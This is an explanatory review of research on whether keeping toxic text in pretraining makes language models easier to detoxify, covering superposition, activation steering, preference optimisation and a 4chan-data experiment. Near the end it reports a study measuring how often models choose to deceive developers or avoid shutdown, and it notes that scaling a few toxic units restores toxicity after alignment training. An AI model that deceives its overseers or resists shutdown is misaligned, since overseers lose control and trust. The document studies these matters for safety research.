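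Subtle hate is clearly still hard to detect for models trained on vastly more text than BERT, whatever their developers removed. Rebalancing the training examples and giving rare classes more weight helped somewhat. The macro F1 of gpt-oss-20b rose to 56.6, but its accuracy on the same data fell from 75.7% to 69.5%.

Modern moderation tools are usually general language models with extra training on labelled examples of harm. MD-Judge, for example, started as Mistral-7B. Such a tool is affected by what the original developer left in the corpus, but it is also trained on thousands of labelled examples, which made up for most of the difference in the BERT experiments. A platform that asks a chat model whether a comment is hateful has no such labels, so its results depend on the corpus and on the chat model's later safety training.

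## Why might exposure to toxic text make toxicity easier to control later?

Li and colleagues suspect that a model trained on filtered text is harder to detoxify because it has only a vague concept of toxicity. They hypothesize that more toxic text in pretraining, up to some limit, gives the model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which a developer can suppress without damaging much else. They draw on research into how neural networks store concepts, but most of it used tiny networks or studied other concepts. It makes the hypothesis plausible but does not show that it holds for toxicity in large models.

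### More concepts than dimensions

A language model turns each token of a text into a list of numbers, called activations. You can think of the list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. For Olmo-1B, the open model that Li and colleagues used for their larger experiments, this space has 1,024 dimensions. A property that the model represents, such as "this text is in French", is called a feature, and researchers often find that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space. The more strongly a text has the property, the further its points lie in that direction.

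Features whose directions are at right angles don't affect one another. But a space with 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 directions at right angles to one another, and a model that predicts web text probably needs to track far more properties than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can get around this limit by storing features in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the features that overlap with it look slightly active too. If each feature is rare, overlapping features seldom occur together, and the network can learn to ignore the faint false signals.

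In one experiment, a network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

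They then changed how often one of five equally important features occurred. When it became more common, the directions of the other four moved away from it. When it became rarer, they moved closer to it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement had no direction for it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes a more general version of this tendency, in which common or important features usually get cleaner directions and squeezing rare ones together adds less error.

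Li and colleagues suggest that if a filter makes toxic text rare, the model's direction for toxicity may end up close to the directions for unrelated, more common concepts. Suppose it lies near the direction for mentions of gay people. A developer who pushes the model away from toxicity would also push it away from mentioning gay people, even in a wedding announcement.

### Measuring the overlap

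Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and the direction of any other feature. If each direction is a vector of length 1, the formula for feature *i* is

entanglement(*i*) = max |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*| over all *j* ≠ *i*

The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The formula uses the absolute value because opposite directions also interfere. Pushing the model away from one feature pushes it towards the other.

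A cleaner direction for toxicity may make other concepts harder to separate. For example, if three features are spread evenly in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to one another, the cosine between any two is −0.5 and each feature has an entanglement of 0.5. If one of them is instead at right angles to the other two, its entanglement falls to 0, but the other two must lie on the same line and have an entanglement of 1.

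The Welch bound gives a lower limit on the worst overlap when *N* features share *M* dimensions:

largest entanglement ≥ √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1) × *M*))

For 12 features in four dimensions, this bound is √(8/44), or about 0.43. It follows from the sum of the squares of all the cosines, which must be at least *N*²/*M*, here 144/4 = 36. Each direction has a cosine of 1 with itself, which contributes 12 to the sum. The squares of the other 132 cosines must therefore add up to at least 24, so they average at least 24/132, or about 0.18. The largest square can't be below the average, so at least one pair has a cosine of about 0.43 or more in absolute value.

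Li and colleagues describe 0.43 as the lowest possible average entanglement, but it is a lower bound for the most entangled pair. Twelve directions in four dimensions can't reach it, because all twelve lines would have to be at the same angle to one another, and at most six lines in that space can be. In the best arrangement, the most entangled pair has an entanglement of 0.5.

### The toy experiment

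To test whether rarer features are more entangled, Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with four layers and only four dimensions. They generated its training data with three cyclic Markov chains. In each chain, the next token depends on the current one, and the tokens repeat in a loop. For example, one chain might run A, B, C, D and back to A, and another A, C, B, D and back to A. Each loop can start at any of its four tokens, so the three chains produce 12 different sequences. Each sequence counts as a feature, so the network has to fit 12 features into four dimensions.

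The researchers made one chain rarer than the other two and varied how much data it contributed. They trained the network 10 times on each mixture, from different random starting points. To find a feature's direction, they trained linear classifiers to tell the feature apart from the others and averaged the classifiers over the possible last tokens.

Sequences from the rare chain were more entangled than the others when the chain contributed little data, but their entanglement fell sharply toward the others' average as it contributed more. Li and colleagues put the natural level of entanglement in this small network at around 0.8, well above the theoretical minimum, so training doesn't spread features out as evenly as it could.

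This supports the claim that rare features overlap more, but only for a network with four dimensions. As the number of features grows, the Welch bound approaches 1/√*M*, where *M* is the number of dimensions. This limit is 0.5 for four dimensions and 0.03 for the 1,024 dimensions of Olmo-1B, so a large model could store millions of features with little overlap. Its toxicity direction may still overlap heavily with another, because training may place related concepts close together. But the shortage of space that causes overlap in the toy experiment is much less severe in a large model.

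Toxicity is also messier than a repeating sequence, partly because it tends to occur together with other things. In the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, when two features often occurred together and there wasn't enough room for both, the network stored their sum as a single feature. Training on more text from a forum where people mention Jews mainly to abuse them might therefore tie the concepts of Jews and toxicity more closely together instead of separating them. The chains in the toy experiment can't show this effect, because each training sequence comes from only one chain.

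A model can also retain a concept whose direction overlaps with others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes two rare features that share a single dimension. A simple nonlinear function can recover both almost perfectly, while any linear function misses at least half of the variation in each. Neural networks contain nonlinear functions, so a model may still recognise toxicity well when its toxicity direction overlaps with other features. But steering usually adds a vector to the model's activations, which is a linear operation and is more likely to disturb other features that share the direction.

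### How inference-time intervention works

Inference-time intervention depends on such a direction. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) developed the method in *Inference-Time Intervention* to make models more truthful, and the 2025 work on toxic data uses it to make them less toxic.

The method changes the output of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that gather information from earlier tokens. Olmo-1B has 384 heads, 16 in each of its 24 layers, and each head produces 64 numbers per token. The researchers first run labelled texts through the model and record every head's output at the last token. For toxicity, Li and colleagues used 8,960 ToxiGen statements that people had rated.

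They then train a probe for each head on four fifths of the statements and test it on the rest. A probe is a linear classifier that multiplies each of the head's 64 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the text is toxic. The weights form the direction in the head's 64-dimensional space that best separates toxic statements from harmless ones.

Many heads have little to do with the concept, and their probes do no better than guessing. The researchers therefore rank the heads by probe accuracy on the held-out statements and change only the highest-ranked ones, which limits the damage to other abilities. Li and colleagues changed 30 heads.

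While the model writes, the method adds a fixed vector to the output of each chosen head:

new output = old output + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the chosen direction, pointing away from toxicity, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. The developer sets the strength α, and Li and colleagues tried 4, 8 and 12. The model repeats the addition for every new token. The shift is several standard deviations long, so it can push a head's activations well outside their normal range, which is one reason strong steering makes text worse.

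The original work shows that a model can represent information internally without using it in its answers. In Meta's LLaMA-7B, probes told true answers from false ones with an accuracy 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's own answers. Steering raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%, but stronger steering also made the answers less helpful. These tests covered truthfulness, not toxicity. Even truthfulness wasn't confined to one direction, since a second probe at right angles to the first still did better than chance.

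### Where a clean direction helps

A clean toxicity direction would make it easier to find the right heads, because a probe can identify a useful head only if toxic and harmless texts produce different activations there. It would also limit side effects. If a developer shifts the activations by 10 units along the toxicity direction, a feature with a cosine of 0.8 to that direction moves by 8 units, while one with a cosine of 0.1 moves by 1. With fewer side effects, the developer could steer more strongly before the text gets noticeably worse.

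Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) make a similar assumption about detoxification in *DESTEIN*. They argue that a steering vector is only meaningful where a linear classifier can separate toxic activations from non-toxic ones, which isn't possible in every part of a model. They steer with the average difference between a model's activations on toxic texts and on polite rewrites of the same texts, adjusting each attention head in proportion to the accuracy of its classifier. They applied this method to five models with more than a billion parameters. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, and how much perplexity rose after steering.

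| Model | Toxic before | Toxic after | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 59% | 16% | 38% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 55% | 17% | 65% |
| OPT-6.7B | 66% | 38% | 106% |
| MPT-7B | 50% | 16% | 27% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 56% | 19% | 19% |

The same treatment worked much better on some models than on others, so steerability seems to depend on the base model. But OPT-6.7B was the most toxic model at the start and the hardest to steer, so a model that writes a lot of toxic text isn't necessarily easy to detoxify. The models differ in size, architecture and training data, so we can't tell from the table whether toxic text in the corpus affected how easy they were to steer.

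Some methods don't need an internal direction for toxicity. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, adjust only the numerical representation of the prompt. Their method adds random noise to it several times, generates a continuation each time and scores the results with Perspective. It then moves the prompt in the direction that seems to lower the score, and stops when the continuation scores below 0.5, usually within a few steps. In most of their tests, it gave the best balance between low toxicity and fluent text. However, each reply takes more computation, and the method relies on an external classifier to recognise toxicity. Even if filtering does make the model's internal concept of toxicity less distinct, a developer could still use such a method, or filter the model's output as Welbl and colleagues did.

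### How often a concept has to appear

Evidence from real language models also links a concept's frequency to how the model stores it. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied facts such as which instrument a musician plays or which city is a country's capital. For each type of fact, they used eight examples to try to fit one linear formula that turns the model's representation of the subject, such as Miles Davis, into its representation of the answer, trumpet. They tested each formula by using it to edit the subject's representation and checking whether the model's answer changed as intended, for example from trumpet to guitar.

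They also counted how often each subject and its answer appeared together in the training data of OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. The more often the pairs appeared together, the better the linear formula worked, with a correlation of 0.82. On average, the edits worked more than 90% of the time once a relation's pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this held at both early and late checkpoints, as long as the model had already seen the pairs often enough.

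Their results also show that a model can answer correctly without storing the fact in this simple form. When asked which constellation a star belongs to, OLMo-7B gave the right answer 84% of the time, but edits based on the linear formula worked only 44% of the time. The stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average in its training data. By analogy, a model trained on filtered text might detect a rare kind of abuse and still be hard to steer away from it.

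Merullo and colleagues didn't change the training data, so this is a correlation. They also left non-factual associations for later work. A fact links two names that are easy to count, but toxicity is harder to count because it ranges from swearing to sarcastic remarks about immigrants.

The thresholds are also very low compared with the amount of toxic text that survives filtering. Even the 0.6% of C4 documents that scored 0.5 or more for toxicity in Welbl's copy would come to about two million, though some are false alarms. If a model needed only a few thousand examples to learn toxicity, as it does to learn a fact, a filtered corpus would have more than enough. The hypothesis may therefore fit specific kinds of abuse, such as the coded language of a small extremist group, better than toxicity in general.

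It also matters whether a model needs a certain number of toxic examples or a certain share of them. In the toy experiment, the rare chain's share of the data rose along with its number of examples, so the effects of the two can't be separated. In OLMo, roughly the same number of examples was enough whether the model had trained on 41 billion tokens or two trillion, which suggests that the number matters more, at least for facts. If that is also true of toxicity, a filter that leaves 0.6% of a corpus toxic would do less harm in a corpus of trillions of tokens than in the roughly 20 billion tokens Li and colleagues used to train their Olmo-1B models. Those models were easier to detoxify when their data included some toxic text, but this may not hold for much longer training runs.

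### What preference optimisation leaves in place

The hypothesis also assumes that post-training doesn't erase what a model learned about toxicity. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT2-medium in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They first trained a probe on 561,808 comments released by Jigsaw, and it identified toxic comments with 94% accuracy.

The researchers then looked for the parts of the network that produce toxic words. Each of GPT2-medium's 24 layers has a block of 4,096 units, and each unit has a key vector and a value vector. When the current activations match the key vector, the unit adds its value vector to them, which makes certain words more likely. They picked out the 128 units whose value vectors were most similar to the probe's direction. Some of these made swearwords more likely, and others did the same for sexual terms or words like "delusional"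 and "hypocritical". Toxicity in this model therefore had several directions, and a single entanglement score for "toxicity" would simplify what the network does.

The team next applied direct preference optimisation, using pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On 1,199 prompts known to provoke very toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The network's parameters had barely changed, and the value vectors of the toxic units were still there, but many tiny changes across the layers had shifted the activations just enough that these units responded less often. When the researchers multiplied the key vectors of only seven toxic units by 10, so that the units responded more easily, the score rose to 0.458.

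Li and colleagues take this as a reason to keep toxic text. They argue that if post-training can't remove a model's knowledge of toxicity, it would be better to give the model a well-developed concept of toxicity that it can use to detect toxic output. But the same result could be an argument for filtering. GPT2-medium presumably has units that promote insults because its training data contained many of them, and a model trained on less abuse might have fewer such units for an attacker to switch back on.

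Lee and colleagues can't settle this question, because they studied one model and didn't vary its pretraining data. That model, GPT2-medium, is also tiny by current standards, and a larger one might store toxicity differently. Lee and colleagues suspect that preference optimisation changed the model so little because it penalises moving too far from the original behaviour. If so, ordinary fine-tuning, which usually has no such penalty, might change the toxic units more.

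## Were models trained on toxic text easier to detoxify?

Li and colleagues tested the idea by pretraining small language models on C4 mixed with different amounts of text from the forum 4chan. More 4chan text made the models' writing more toxic, but up to a point it also made them easier to detoxify. After preference optimisation, models trained on some 4chan text were much less toxic than the model trained only on C4, on both ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. After steering, they were much less toxic on ToxiGen, but on RealToxicityPrompts most of the advantage disappears when you compare models that lost the same amount of general ability.

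### How the team mixed the data

Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) published the 4chan text in *Raiders of the Lost Kek*. It contains 134.5 million posts from the forum's "Politically Incorrect" board, dated June 2016 to November 2019. The board has very little moderation, and its users post anonymously.

Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text, from C4, constant so that no model could do worse from training on less of it. They added enough 4chan posts to make up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the corpus, which increased the total from 20.1 billion tokens to as many as 25.7 billion. These percentages are approximate, since the totals put the largest 4chan share at about 22%. The team pretrained Olmo-1B from scratch twice on each mixture, from different random starting points. They included the 25% mixture only to make sure the range contained the best share, and didn't recommend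 using that much.

Longpre's team started with unfiltered text and removed toxic pages, whereas this experiment starts with a filtered corpus, C4, and adds toxic posts from another source. The model trained on C4 alone therefore reasonably approximates what a developer would get by filtering, but the models trained with added toxic posts don't quite match what a developer would get without filtering.

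### What the models learned before any treatment

The team first asked each base model whether statements from ToxiGen were toxic, with four worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. The models improved steadily as the share of 4chan text rose. ToxiGen scores barely changed in Longpre's study, perhaps because long fine-tuning hid the models' weakness, although the two experiments also changed the data in different ways.

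General ability hardly changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 31.2% without 4chan text to 32.8% when 4chan made up 20% of the training data, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. These scores come from checkpoints trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger corpora had no advantage. Guessing would score 25%, so MMLU can't show much difference in knowledge between models this weak. Their average on eight other tests was 51% or 52% at every share of 4chan text.

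Li and colleagues then looked inside the models. Using the 8,960 rated ToxiGen statements, they compared the accuracy of the attention heads' probes in the model without 4chan text and the one that had the most. Probes on the second model were more accurate on average, with a p-value of 0.0002. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points. (An interval that narrow would normally go with a much smaller p-value, so the two figures may come from different tests.)

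An average gain of about one point is small, but the best heads matter more than the average because steering changes only those. The 4chan model had more heads with very accurate probes. Still, the test compares the heads of only two trained networks, so it gives little information about how much the result would vary between training runs. It also uses the model with 25% 4chan text, which was harder to steer than the one with 10%. Probe accuracy alone could explain that difference only if the 25% model's probes were less accurate.

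The team also listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction and counted about 6 toxic ones for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model. The 4chan model's list includes "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jew" and "Jews", and the clean model's list includes "Gay". Both directions therefore seem to mix insults with mentions of people who are often insulted. Papasavva and colleagues found that almost a million posts on the board mention Jews, and many of its posts are antisemitic. Steering a model trained on them away from toxicity might therefore also make it avoid writing about Jews, which the toxicity scores would not show.

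### Prompting and steering

The next table compares the clean model with the one whose training data included 10% 4chan text. The first treatment was an instruction to be respectful, unbiased and free of toxic content, and the others were inference-time intervention at three strengths. Each model continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scored the continuations from 0 to 100. The loss is cross-entropy on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

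| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Polite instruction | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
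| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model, but after every treatment it was less toxic. Weak steering cut its ToxiGen score by two thirds, from 49.50 to 16.25, but cut the clean model's score by only an eighth, from 41.40 to 36.30. The polite instruction nearly halved the 4chan model's RealToxicityPrompts score but barely changed the clean model's.

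The rows are not a fair comparison, though, because the same steering strength damaged the 4chan model more. Medium steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.23 and the clean model's by 0.12. Strong steering raised them by 0.61 and 0.28, respectively. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, strong steering raised perplexity by 84% for the 4chan model and 32% for the clean one.

This is the opposite of what the hypothesis seems to predict, since a less entangled direction should let a developer push along it with fewer side effects. Part of the reason may be that the size of the push depends on how much a head's activations normally vary along the toxicity direction. If a model represents toxicity more distinctly, its activations may vary more along that direction, and the same setting would push them further.

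### Comparing the models at the same loss

It is fairer to compare the two models at settings where their losses are similar. The closest pair in the table is the clean model under strong steering, with a loss of 2.88, and the 4chan model under medium steering, with a loss of 2.85. In this pair, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33).

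Drawing straight lines between the measured points gives rough estimates for other levels of loss.

| Loss | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 34.5 | 16.3 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
| 2.72 | 28.3 | 13.4 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| 2.85 | 21.4 | 8.2 | 14.7 | 14.3 |

The 4chan model leads by 13 to 18 points on ToxiGen at every steering level. On RealToxicityPrompts, its lead is about four points when steering is light and close to zero when steering is heavy. The result for the polite instruction also looks less impressive when compared with the steered clean model. The instruction brought the 4chan model to 24.84 on RealToxicityPrompts at a loss of 2.62, and weak steering brought the clean model to 24.83 at a loss of 2.63.

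The two tests' results probably differ because the team found the steering direction with ToxiGen statements and used ToxiGen prompts in one of the tests. Any overlap between those statements and prompts would further inflate the ToxiGen results. The 4chan model may also benefit more from this direction because the board's racism is more like ToxiGen's statements about minorities than the swearing in many RealToxicityPrompts sentences. A developer who wants to reduce every kind of toxicity, including kinds not used to find the direction, should give more weight to the RealToxicityPrompts results.

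Weak steering of the 4chan model beat fine-tuning, preference optimisation and two methods that label toxic text during pretraining. Li and colleagues say it beat all their baselines at the lowest loss, but several treatments of the clean model had a lower loss, and strong steering of the clean model gave a lower score on RealToxicityPrompts.

In a separate test with automatically generated jailbreak prompts, both models were very vulnerable without steering, and strong steering protected the 4chan model somewhat better than the clean one.

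### Fine-tuning and preference optimisation

The team also applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation to models pretrained on up to 20% 4chan text, because most developers don't shape their models by steering.

| 4chan share | Fine-tuning: ToxiGen | Fine-tuning: RealToxicityPrompts | Fine-tuning: loss | Preference: ToxiGen | Preference: RealToxicityPrompts | Preference: loss |
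|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 2.69 | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 2.73 | 26.88 | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 2.75 | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

4chan text made little difference with fine-tuning. At 10% 4chan text, the ToxiGen score fell from 39.27 to 37.62 and the loss rose slightly.

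Preference optimisation provides the study's best evidence for the hypothesis. At 10%, the ToxiGen score fell from 38.86 to 27.45 and the RealToxicityPrompts score from 29.67 to 13.02, while the loss rose by only 0.02. Here the advantage appears on both tests, differences in damage can't explain it, and it doesn't depend on a direction found with ToxiGen.

The weak point is that preference optimisation lowered the clean model's scores by only about two points. The team used UltraFeedback, a collection of general preferences between chatbot answers, and fine-tuned on general instructions and code. Neither was designed to reduce abuse. A developer worried about toxicity would use pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, as Lee and colleagues did, and the clean model might then catch up.

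Oddly, general preference data also cut the 4chan model's score on RealToxicityPrompts by 72%, from 46.08 to 13.02, but the clean model's by only 5%. One possible explanation is that the 4chan model's toxicity is tied to a style of writing. Posts on the board are full of slang that ordinary web pages don't use, so a model trained on both may learn two distinct styles. A polite instruction or a few thousand careful chatbot answers may then be enough to move it out of the forum style, which would remove most of the abuse too. The clean model's remaining toxicity comes from ordinary web pages and isn't tied to a separate style. If this is right, the result might not hold for models trained on the abuse scattered through news comments and blogs, because that abuse doesn't have a style of its own. Training on abusive text from many kinds of website would test this.

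### Why the benefit turns back beyond 10%

On ToxiGen, the steered models became less toxic as the 4chan share rose to 10%, and then more toxic at higher shares, though they were still less toxic than the steered clean model. Li and colleagues call this a smile-shaped curve, and the preference optimisation results have a similar shape.

The likely reason is that 4chan text has two effects that grow at different rates. Each extra batch of posts makes the base model more toxic, leaving more for a treatment to remove. Each batch also improves the model's representation of toxicity, but probably by less each time, as in the team's toy experiment. Past some point, more toxic text would therefore add toxicity without making it much easier to control. The team did not measure the two effects separately and left the exact relationship for later work.

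The turning point is uncertain. After preference optimisation, the lowest ToxiGen score came at 15% and the lowest RealToxicityPrompts score at 10%, but the two shares differed by less than a point on each test. The team also chose the 10% model because it did best on ToxiGen after steering, then reported its ToxiGen scores, which makes its results look slightly better than they should. But a neighbouring share did nearly as well in the preference results, so a lucky choice can't explain the whole effect.

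Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share of toxic text by experiment. Applying the 10% figure to a corpus of two trillion tokens would be unwise, because it would require 200 billion tokens of forum text, about 36 times as much as the team's most toxic mixture contained. If the number of toxic examples matters more than their share, as it seems to for facts, an ordinary web corpus might already contain enough.

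### How toxic the 4chan text was

The team inaccurately describes C4 as almost purely non-toxic and 4chan as almost completely toxic. When Papasavva and colleagues scored 4chan posts with Perspective in January 2020, only 37% were above 0.5 for toxicity, and 27% were for severe toxicity, a stricter measure that is less sensitive to friendly swearing. The rest include plenty of ordinary argument about elections and the news, though some are surely hateful in ways that Perspective misses. For example, the board's users have their own coded vocabulary for Jews.

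By Perspective's scores, a corpus with 10% 4chan text would be roughly 4% toxic. That is close to the 4.3% of documents that Gehman and colleagues found to be toxic in GPT-2's training corpus, although a share of posts and a share of documents are not quite comparable. The "10% toxic" model may therefore have been trained on about as much abuse as a model trained on unfiltered web text. If so, the study is more informative about filtering than its title suggests, because it compares a filtered corpus with one of normal toxicity rather than an unusually toxic one.

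The posts also differ from C4 in ways unrelated to abuse. The average thread has about 40 posts, so a model sees people answering, mocking and correcting one another. In Dang and colleagues' tests of hate-speech recognition, ordinary forum conversation worked at least as well for BERT as abusive posts, and the same might be true of steerability. The experiments lack a control model trained with 10% polite forum text, so it is unclear whether the abuse or the conversation made the difference.

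### Other limits of the experiment

The corpora with more 4chan text were also larger, by up to 28%. This probably matters little at a 10% share of 4chan text, where the corpus is only about a tenth larger, and the unsteered models' losses barely differ. A bigger problem is that Olmo-1B is a small model trained on only about 20 billion tokens. It may lack a clear representation of toxicity simply because it represents few concepts clearly.

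Two runs per mixture are better than the single run that most pretraining studies can afford. The team's charts show how much results varied, but its tables don't, so differences of a point or two are hard to judge. This variation can't explain the large gaps on ToxiGen and after preference optimisation.

Perspective provided the only toxicity scores for the models' output, so the results are subject to the circularity and blind spots of any automatic score. Strong steering adds another risk, because a model with a loss of 3.23 may be writing broken or evasive text, which Perspective is unlikely to score as toxic. Part of the fall to 2.63 on ToxiGen could come from such text.

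The team's claim to have a "definitive answer" about whether to filter toxic data is too strong, because they showed only that adding text from one forum made one small model easier to detoxify by some methods.

### Larger and later experiments

Li and colleagues published their peer-reviewed study in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. As of October 2026, no other team seems to have published a replication, successful or not, and nobody seems to have run the same test on a larger model. Three experiments from early 2026 are similar, each with a different kind of unwanted text.

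The most similar result comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which studied text about AI systems that behave badly, for example by deceiving their developers or avoiding shutdown. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. For some models they added about 1% machine-written documents of this kind, and for others they removed most discussion of AI. Every model then went through the same fine-tuning and preference optimisation. The table shows how often each model picked the bad action in two-option questions.

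| Pretraining data | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Bad-AI documents added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Bad-AI documents added in the last tenth | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Bad-AI documents added at the very end | 73.5% | 45.7% |

The first three rows follow the pattern that Li and colleagues found. The model trained on the most text about bad behaviour was the worst of the three before post-training and the best after it, while the filtered model hardly changed. Tice and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may be at work. But models trained on these documents only late in training ended up worse than the one trained on ordinary text, even though they saw about a tenth as many of them. The benefit seems to take time to develop, so a developer who added toxic text at the end of pretraining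 might get only the harm.

The evidence is still limited. Tice and colleagues could afford only one run per model, at about $35,000 each. The model trained throughout on documents about AI behaving badly also started behaving better before post-training began, which they couldn't explain. Adding documents that describe AI systems behaving well was most effective, lowering the rate after post-training to 13.2%.

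In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One model trained only on text rated safe. The others also trained on treated versions of harmful text, such as rewritten passages that explain the danger, starting at the beginning or after 20% or 60% of pretraining. Straight after pretraining, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to go along with harmful requests. This supports the idea that a model can learn too little about harm, but it doesn't support adding raw abuse, since none of the models trained on the harmful text in its original form.

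The study also found that probes separated safe text from harmful text most cleanly when models saw the treated text from the start of training. Yet with ordinary text generation, the safest base models were those that first saw it after 20% or 60% of training. Starting earlier helped only with a generation method that checks for a learned warning marker and drops risky continuations. A clear internal concept of harmful text seems to help most when a method uses it directly, as steering does.

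In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the pretraining data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They then trained the largest models to refuse medical questions while answering others. When the filter had replaced individual medical words and phrases with a placeholder, the model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing many ordinary questions. Filtering made the model easier to control in this case, which seems to conflict with the idea that models are easier to steer away from material they have seen in training.

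But when the filter had removed whole documents, as most toxicity filters do, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford also argue that refusing medical questions is easier than recognising toxicity. A model only has to detect unfamiliar words, whereas an insult is often made of words it has seen many times in harmless sentences. Their filtered models were about as good as the unfiltered one at telling medical text from other text, but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Telling abuse from ordinary talk about the same people is probably more like telling neurology from infectious disease.

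## What happens when toxic text is kept but labelled or rewritten?

A developer can keep toxic text in the corpus with a warning label, or have another model rewrite it into something harmless, instead of deleting it. In most published comparisons, both treatments did better than filtering, and labels also seem to help a model recognise harmful text. But most of the models are small, and several of the tests measure whether a model complies with dangerous requests rather than whether it writes abuse. The protection can also disappear when someone other than the developer controls the model.

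### Labels that work as a switch

*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023) proposes two ways to label pretraining text. MEDA adds the raw toxicity score to each text, so a toxic post might begin with "toxicity: 0.8". INST adds a sentence that tells the model whether the text is toxic. To get non-toxic output later, the developer starts the prompt with a low score or the non-toxic instruction.

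INST worked better. It cut the probability of toxic output by up to 61% and preserved accuracy on five standard language tasks. It also raised scores on four bias-detection tests by 1.3%, whereas the ordinary toxicity filters in Longpre's study all lowered recognition of toxicity. In the 4chan experiment, though, a lightly steered model trained on some forum posts wrote less toxic text than models trained with either label.

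In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared a similar method, called conditional training, with filtering and with three training objectives that penalise undesirable text or give it less weight. Their models had around 100 million parameters, and the undesirable text they studied was toxic language, personal details and badly formatted code.

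Conditional training adds two new tokens to the vocabulary, one meaning good and one meaning bad. A classifier scores each sentence, and the developer puts the matching token in front of it. With words standing in for the tokens, a training text might read:

*(good)* The match ended two all. *(bad)* The referee is a blind idiot. *(good)* The replay is on Tuesday.

The model learns to predict each sentence given its label. At generation, the developer puts the good token after the user's prompt, and the model writes the kind of text that usually follows that token. In symbols,

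P(text | good) ∝ P(good | text) × P(text)

The model starts from the text that is likely anyway, P(text), and favours whatever the classifier would probably have called good.

Filtering is meant to achieve the same result, since a filtered model reads only text that the classifier labelled good. But the conditional model also learns words and facts from the bad sentences, and it reads many polite sentences that come straight after an insult, which gives it practice at responding calmly to toxic prompts. A filtered model gets much less of that practice, which may be one reason the filtered models in earlier experiments still continued so many toxic prompts with more abuse.

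Conditional training gave the best trade-off of the five methods. It cut undesirable output by up to a factor of ten, with and without provoking prompts, and the models did about as well on other tasks as ordinary ones. It also worked much better than pretraining a model normally and then fine-tuning it with the same feedback. Gehman's team similarly found that labels added after pretraining barely helped GPT-2.

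### Scoring and rewriting a whole corpus

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined labels with rewriting. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on educational web pages, code, mathematics and other text, and scored the web text for safety from 0 to 5.

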